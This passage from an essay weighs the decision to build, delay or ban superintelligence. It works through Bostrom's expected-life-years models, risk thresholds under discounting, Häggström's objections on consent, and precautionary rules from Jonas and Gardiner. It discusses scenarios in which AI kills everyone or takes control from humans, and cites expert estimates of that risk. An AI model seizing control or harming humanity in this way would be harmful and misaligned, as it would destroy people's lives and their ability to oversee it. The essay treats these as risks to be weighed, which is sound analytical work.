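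Someone who says that we would lose nothing by relinquishing superintelligence can't use this argument. Waiting was worth 65 only because success was worth 100 and the present 40. If success were worth no more than the present, even the best news would leave us no better off, and we would have lost 5 by waiting for it. Anyone who wants to keep the choice open because superintelligence might turn out well has already accepted that we could lose something by never building it.

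## Unequal risks as a reason to refrain

An opponent of superintelligence may think that it is a bad gamble, because failure would kill everyone, while success would lengthen and improve lives that most people already find worth living. She can admit that this improvement would be wonderful and still refuse to risk everyone's life for it. Her refusal doesn't depend on thinking that life is already as good as it could be.

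The argument from unequal risks passes the reversal test. Its proponents oppose increasing our problem-solving capacity because of what the increase might destroy, and they oppose reducing it because we would be worse off and probably no safer. Neither judgement implies that the present amount is best. But they still have to say how unequal the stakes are, and how likely disaster must be before we should refuse superintelligence.

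### Expected losses and expected gains

Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, so the size of the possible loss isn't enough to decide the question. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 99% chance of gaining 20. The loss would be fifty times as large as the gain, but the expected loss is 10 and the expected gain is almost 20. Parents who drive their children to the beach risk the whole family's lives for a day out, but we don't call them reckless, because a fatal crash is so unlikely.

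The opponent might answer that we should be especially averse to risk when we could lose everything. Bostrom and Ord reply that even if we were very averse to risk, and ignored every benefit except safety, greater intelligence could still be worth having, because it might protect us from pandemics, other natural hazards, and threats nobody yet understands. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster therefore has to compare the total risk with and without the change.

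Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping us out each year. Over a century that adds up to about 9.5%, and over a thousand years to 63%. If a superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise remove these dangers, building it would make us safer in the long run. If the other dangers came to only 0.001% a year, the same superintelligence would make us less safe for thousands of years.

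Bostrom and Ord were writing about cleverer people, who would be much less likely than a superintelligence to kill everyone. Their reply shows that refraining has risks, but not that it is riskier than building superintelligence. People could also reduce the other dangers without superintelligence, such as by making better vaccines and dismantling nuclear weapons.

### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. Whether and when the patient should have the operation depends on his attitude to risk, how much he cares about later years, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

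The comparison shows that doing nothing does not make us safe, but it fits each of us better than it fits humanity. Each of us will die, whereas humanity has no fatal illness that we know of, because children replace their parents.

Launching superintelligence would also expose everyone to the same risk at once. If eight billion people each had separate surgery with a 5% risk of death, about 400 million would die and the rest would survive. A single launch with a 5% risk of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but a 95% chance of killing nobody and a 5% chance of leaving no survivors. Someone who cares about future generations, or about whether anyone survives to remember us, will think the shared risk much worse.

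### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes a death rate of about 0.07% a year after a successful launch, which gives people an average of about 1,400 more years of life (1/0.0007).

The general rule uses four quantities. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching now raises people's expected quality-adjusted years if the probability x of killing everyone satisfies:

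x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life would be no better but much longer, the limit is about 97%, as before. If each year would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

The opponent described success as an improvement on a tolerable life, and 1,400 years may seem more than that. Bostrom also considers a success that raises the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because the causes of ageing turn out to be hard to treat. The limit then falls to 33%. (It rises again to 67% if those years would be twice as good.)

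Both limits assume that a year of life is equally valuable whenever we live it. Some people care less about a year just because it is further away. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life that is 23 years away is worth about half as much to them as this year, so centuries of extra life add little. The 40 years we have now come to about 18 discounted years, and the 1,400 years to about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

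People may also value added years less when they already have many. Few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from research in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so we should accept the gamble only with at least a 60% chance of winning.

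Bostrom's formulas give these limits for a choice between now and never, if life would be longer but no better:

| How we value later years | Success brings 60 years | Success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 33% | 97% |
| Added years count for less | 26% | 93% |
| We discount the future by 3% a year | 15% | 44% |
| Both | 11% | 35% |

An opponent who expects a modest improvement and cares most about the near future can therefore reject risks that an enthusiast would accept, without either of them making an arithmetic mistake. But even the lowest limit on acceptable risk is well above zero. To refuse even the smallest risk, the opponent would have to think that the improvement is worthless or that a formula like this leaves out something important.

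### When to wait and when to refuse for good

We could also wait for a safer launch, and discounting can greatly change the best delay. These are Bostrom's results when the initial risk is 50%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | All years count equally | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good, added years count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | 1.9 years |
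| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |

The best delay is a few years whatever we assume if safety improves quickly, but it depends on how much we value distant rewards if safety improves slowly. Discounting those rewards makes us more willing to wait if superintelligence would mainly add years at the end of our lives. If it would also make life much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

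For the people whose interests the model counts, some of the long delays amount to never launching, because almost all of them would be dead after 142 years. The model still produces a launch date because it assumes that the risk keeps falling forever, so waiting eventually makes a launch safe.

In this model, never launching is the best choice only when the risk starts above the limit and doesn't fall. The limit is 97% if all years count equally and 44% with a 3% discount. The same would be true if safety research made some progress but stopped for good while the risk was still above the limit. A supporter of a permanent ban who relied on this model would have to argue that the risk will stay above the limit, as Stop AI believes, and not just that it is high today.

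(Bostrom's table for the case in which all years count equally seems to contain a mistake. If a 95% risk falls by 1% a year, it gives a delay of 14 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

In the model, even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify launching at once. If we discount the future by 3% and the risk falls by 10% a year, we should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after a successful launch would be. A greater reward makes it more important to get there safely as well as soon.

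In the paper's basic model, the recommended launch date stays the same as time passes. If the best delay is three years today, it will be two years next year, because the risk will have fallen by then. One reader of the paper suspected that repeating the calculation each year, for a new population, would postpone the launch endlessly. People might still keep postponing it, but for reasons outside the model.

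### Whose risk it is

The best date to launch superintelligence isn't the same for everyone. Suppose a successful launch would give each person 20 more healthy years. A woman of 85 with 5 years left would then have 25, so by the simplest model she should accept a risk of up to 80%. A girl of ten with 75 years left would have 95, so she should accept at most 21%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. If we give priority to the worst off, he thinks this is a reason for everyone to launch sooner. He adds that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so these concerns roughly cancel out.

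In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper appalling, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most. He objects that the models measure only well-being and ignore what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

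He is probably right about what she would say, but it is less clear what her answer would show. She may not believe the offer, may never have thought about how she would feel at 85, or may be biased towards the life she knows. Häggström anticipates the reply that people are confused about their own preferences, and calls it paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject the kind that risks everyone's life to make some lives longer.

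Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree would in effect forbid superintelligence, and that this may be asking too much. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds it. This fits the surgery analogy, since a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds.

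A permanent ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including some who are dying. We usually think it worse to impose a danger on people than to withhold a benefit from them, so a lack of consent is a stronger objection to launching superintelligence than to banning it. But although consent determines who may take the risk, it doesn't change what people would lose by refusing. A patient has the right to refuse a heart operation, but he then gives up the years it might have given him.

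Bostrom answered several similar criticisms from other readers. He agreed that in the surgery case the patient makes the final decision, but said we can still work out the advantages and disadvantages to help him choose. He also said he wouldn't endorse a purely person-affecting view, and had studied it as one part of a more complicated morality. He said he had discussed people's hopes for their children, and added that people also have hopes for their parents.

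Häggström suspects that this restriction lets Bostrom avoid responsibility. If anyone calls his conclusions reckless, he can say they only follow from a view he doesn't hold. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also sums it up as advice to move quickly towards the capability and slow down before deployment, and he says without qualification that the right comparison is surgery, not roulette. He admitted to a reader that people might well quote the paper without its caveats.

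Another reader noticed that the simplest model gives the same result for two very different cases. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most of us would call the second a massacre, and the first may be worse, because it would probably leave nobody to continue humanity. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. That difference seems small if the people who launch the machine know the odds.

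The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers thought that a superintelligence might instead keep people alive in misery, or let a few powerful people enslave everybody else. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary years are good, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 65%, and much further if those years were much worse. The possibility of such outcomes strengthens the opponent's case more than any change in the discount rate, if she has some reason to think they are likely.

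### Future generations

Suppose an alchemist in the year 1300 had offered humanity an elixir with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 96% chance of killing them all. If people then had 40 years left on average, Bostrom's simplest model would favor drinking it, since 4% of 1,400 is 56. We are glad nobody made such a choice, and not only because we wouldn't exist. It seems wrong for one generation to risk all future generations for its own benefit.

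Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the recommended wait before launching superintelligence. One reader supposed that people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of those who come after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic model recommends launching after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and people can expect to live 774 years on average. If they accept about 697 years instead, they can wait almost 22 years, which halves the risk to them and all future people, to 16%.

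On an impersonal view, waiting loses even less. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered how many lives we might lose by settling the universe later than we could. The number is vast, but he argued that safety matters far more than speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of it. On this view, we should therefore accept that delay to reduce the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. The forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies this essay as the source of the view that threats to human existence deserve extraordinary moral weight, which many effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can) apply to AI.

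Suppose launching a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of ending humanity, and this risk falls by 5% of its current value each year. Suppose also that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year until a successful superintelligence removes them. Under Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people now alive, we should launch at once. If we care only about whether humanity survives, we should wait as long as another year reduces the launch risk by more than the risk it adds from other dangers. At the start, a year of waiting removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds about 0.1. The reduction and the added risk become equal after some 32 years, when the launch risk is about 2%. At the present rate, roughly two billion people would die during that time.

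*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes a similar comparison for a company developing AI. An extra month of research makes the rest of development safer, but people remain exposed to the dangers of existing systems during that month. The delay is worthwhile only if the added safety outweighs the risk from that extra month of exposure.

On the impersonal view, a permanent ban on superintelligence could be much worse than a delay. If humanity could achieve only a hundredth as much without superintelligence as with it, never launching is worth 1 and a successful launch is worth 100. Even a launch with a 50% chance of extinction would then be better than a permanent ban, and a long wait for a safer launch would be better than either. This answers the opponent's objection that launching risks everything for a mere improvement, because the improvement makes up most of the value at stake.

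She could dispute the number by arguing that people might settle other planets, cure most diseases and create great art without superintelligence, only more slowly. If they could achieve 90% as much, never launching would be better than launching at any risk above 10%. A permanent ban would then be reasonable if we expected the risk to stay above 10%. The ban would still give up a tenth of the best future, which is a great loss because that future is so large.

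### How likely experts think disaster is

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when governments would pause superintelligence out of self-interest. It uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, including both extinction and permanent loss of control. In support, it cites extinction forecasts with a median of around 5% and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom thought there was at least a 10% chance of a disaster this severe. The survey dates from 2023, so it provides little evidence of how experts have reacted to the systems built since then.

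Some prominent people have given higher figures more recently. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI would take control from humans at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going really badly at 25% that year. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. At the other extreme, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a median chance of about 0.4% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

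These people weren't all answering the same question. Extinction is worse than things going really badly, and forecasts for this century differ from forecasts for a launch tomorrow. Most were estimating what will happen if companies and governments behave as expected, including any precautions they take. Bostrom's limits apply to the risk of launching immediately, which is probably higher than the risk of launching after years of research.

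Even so, the estimates show where people disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares can oppose a launch under almost any view about the value of success, because their estimate of the risk is higher than nearly all the limits. An estimate of 5% is below every limit in the table for launching now or never, so someone who holds it would need to care about more than the expected years of life of people now alive to prefer never. She might still want to wait until the risk was lower.

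### Rules against gambling with everything

Estimates of the risk range from less than 1% to near certainty, so an opponent of superintelligence may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on them. Hans Jonas proposed one in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology could end humanity, we should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of bliss, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He thought we might risk everything to avert the worst evil, but never to obtain the highest good, because we can live without it.

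This rule lets the opponent reject the gamble without implying that the present is ideal. But almost any powerful new technology has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, so the rule forbids far too much if she applies it to every risk. If she limits it to serious risks, she has to say what counts as serious, and she may need the estimates after all.

The rule also gives no clear answer if refraining endangers humanity too. Suppose an engineered plague is likely to kill everyone within a century, and only a superintelligence could stop it. Building one would then be a gamble to avert the worst evil, and Jonas allowed such gambles. We don't know that we face anything like this, but we also can't assume that a world without superintelligence is safe.

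We can also apply the reversal test to the amount of risk. Suppose an opponent won't add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, even to cure most diseases. We can ask whether she would give up existing cures to remove one percentage point, perhaps by closing every laboratory that could create a dangerous virus. She is consistent if she would, but otherwise she has to explain why the present balance between safety and medicine is the right one.

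She might say she wants to close only the most dangerous laboratories, because the others do more good than harm. This is sensible, but she is now weighing risks against benefits, and has to do the same for a superintelligence.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to describe more exactly when caution of this kind is reasonable. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), he defended the rule of choosing whichever option has the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

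- We have no reliable probabilities.
- We care relatively little about what we might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that we can't accept.
- The outcomes we are worried about are realistic.

Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and enough experts take the risk seriously for us to call it realistic. It is more debatable whether we lack reliable probabilities. Estimates vary widely, but they may converge somewhat as researchers learn more. The rule would no longer apply if the probabilities became reliable, so the ban it supports may be temporary.

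The condition about gains is the most problematic. A healthy thirty-year-old woman who loves her life may care little about anything a superintelligence could add to it. A man with motor neurone disease is unlikely to agree, because the minimum that a ban guarantees him is an early death. The two sides disagree about whether the possible gains matter much. The opponent has to show that we would lose little by giving up superintelligence before she can use Gardiner's rule, so she can't use the rule to show it.
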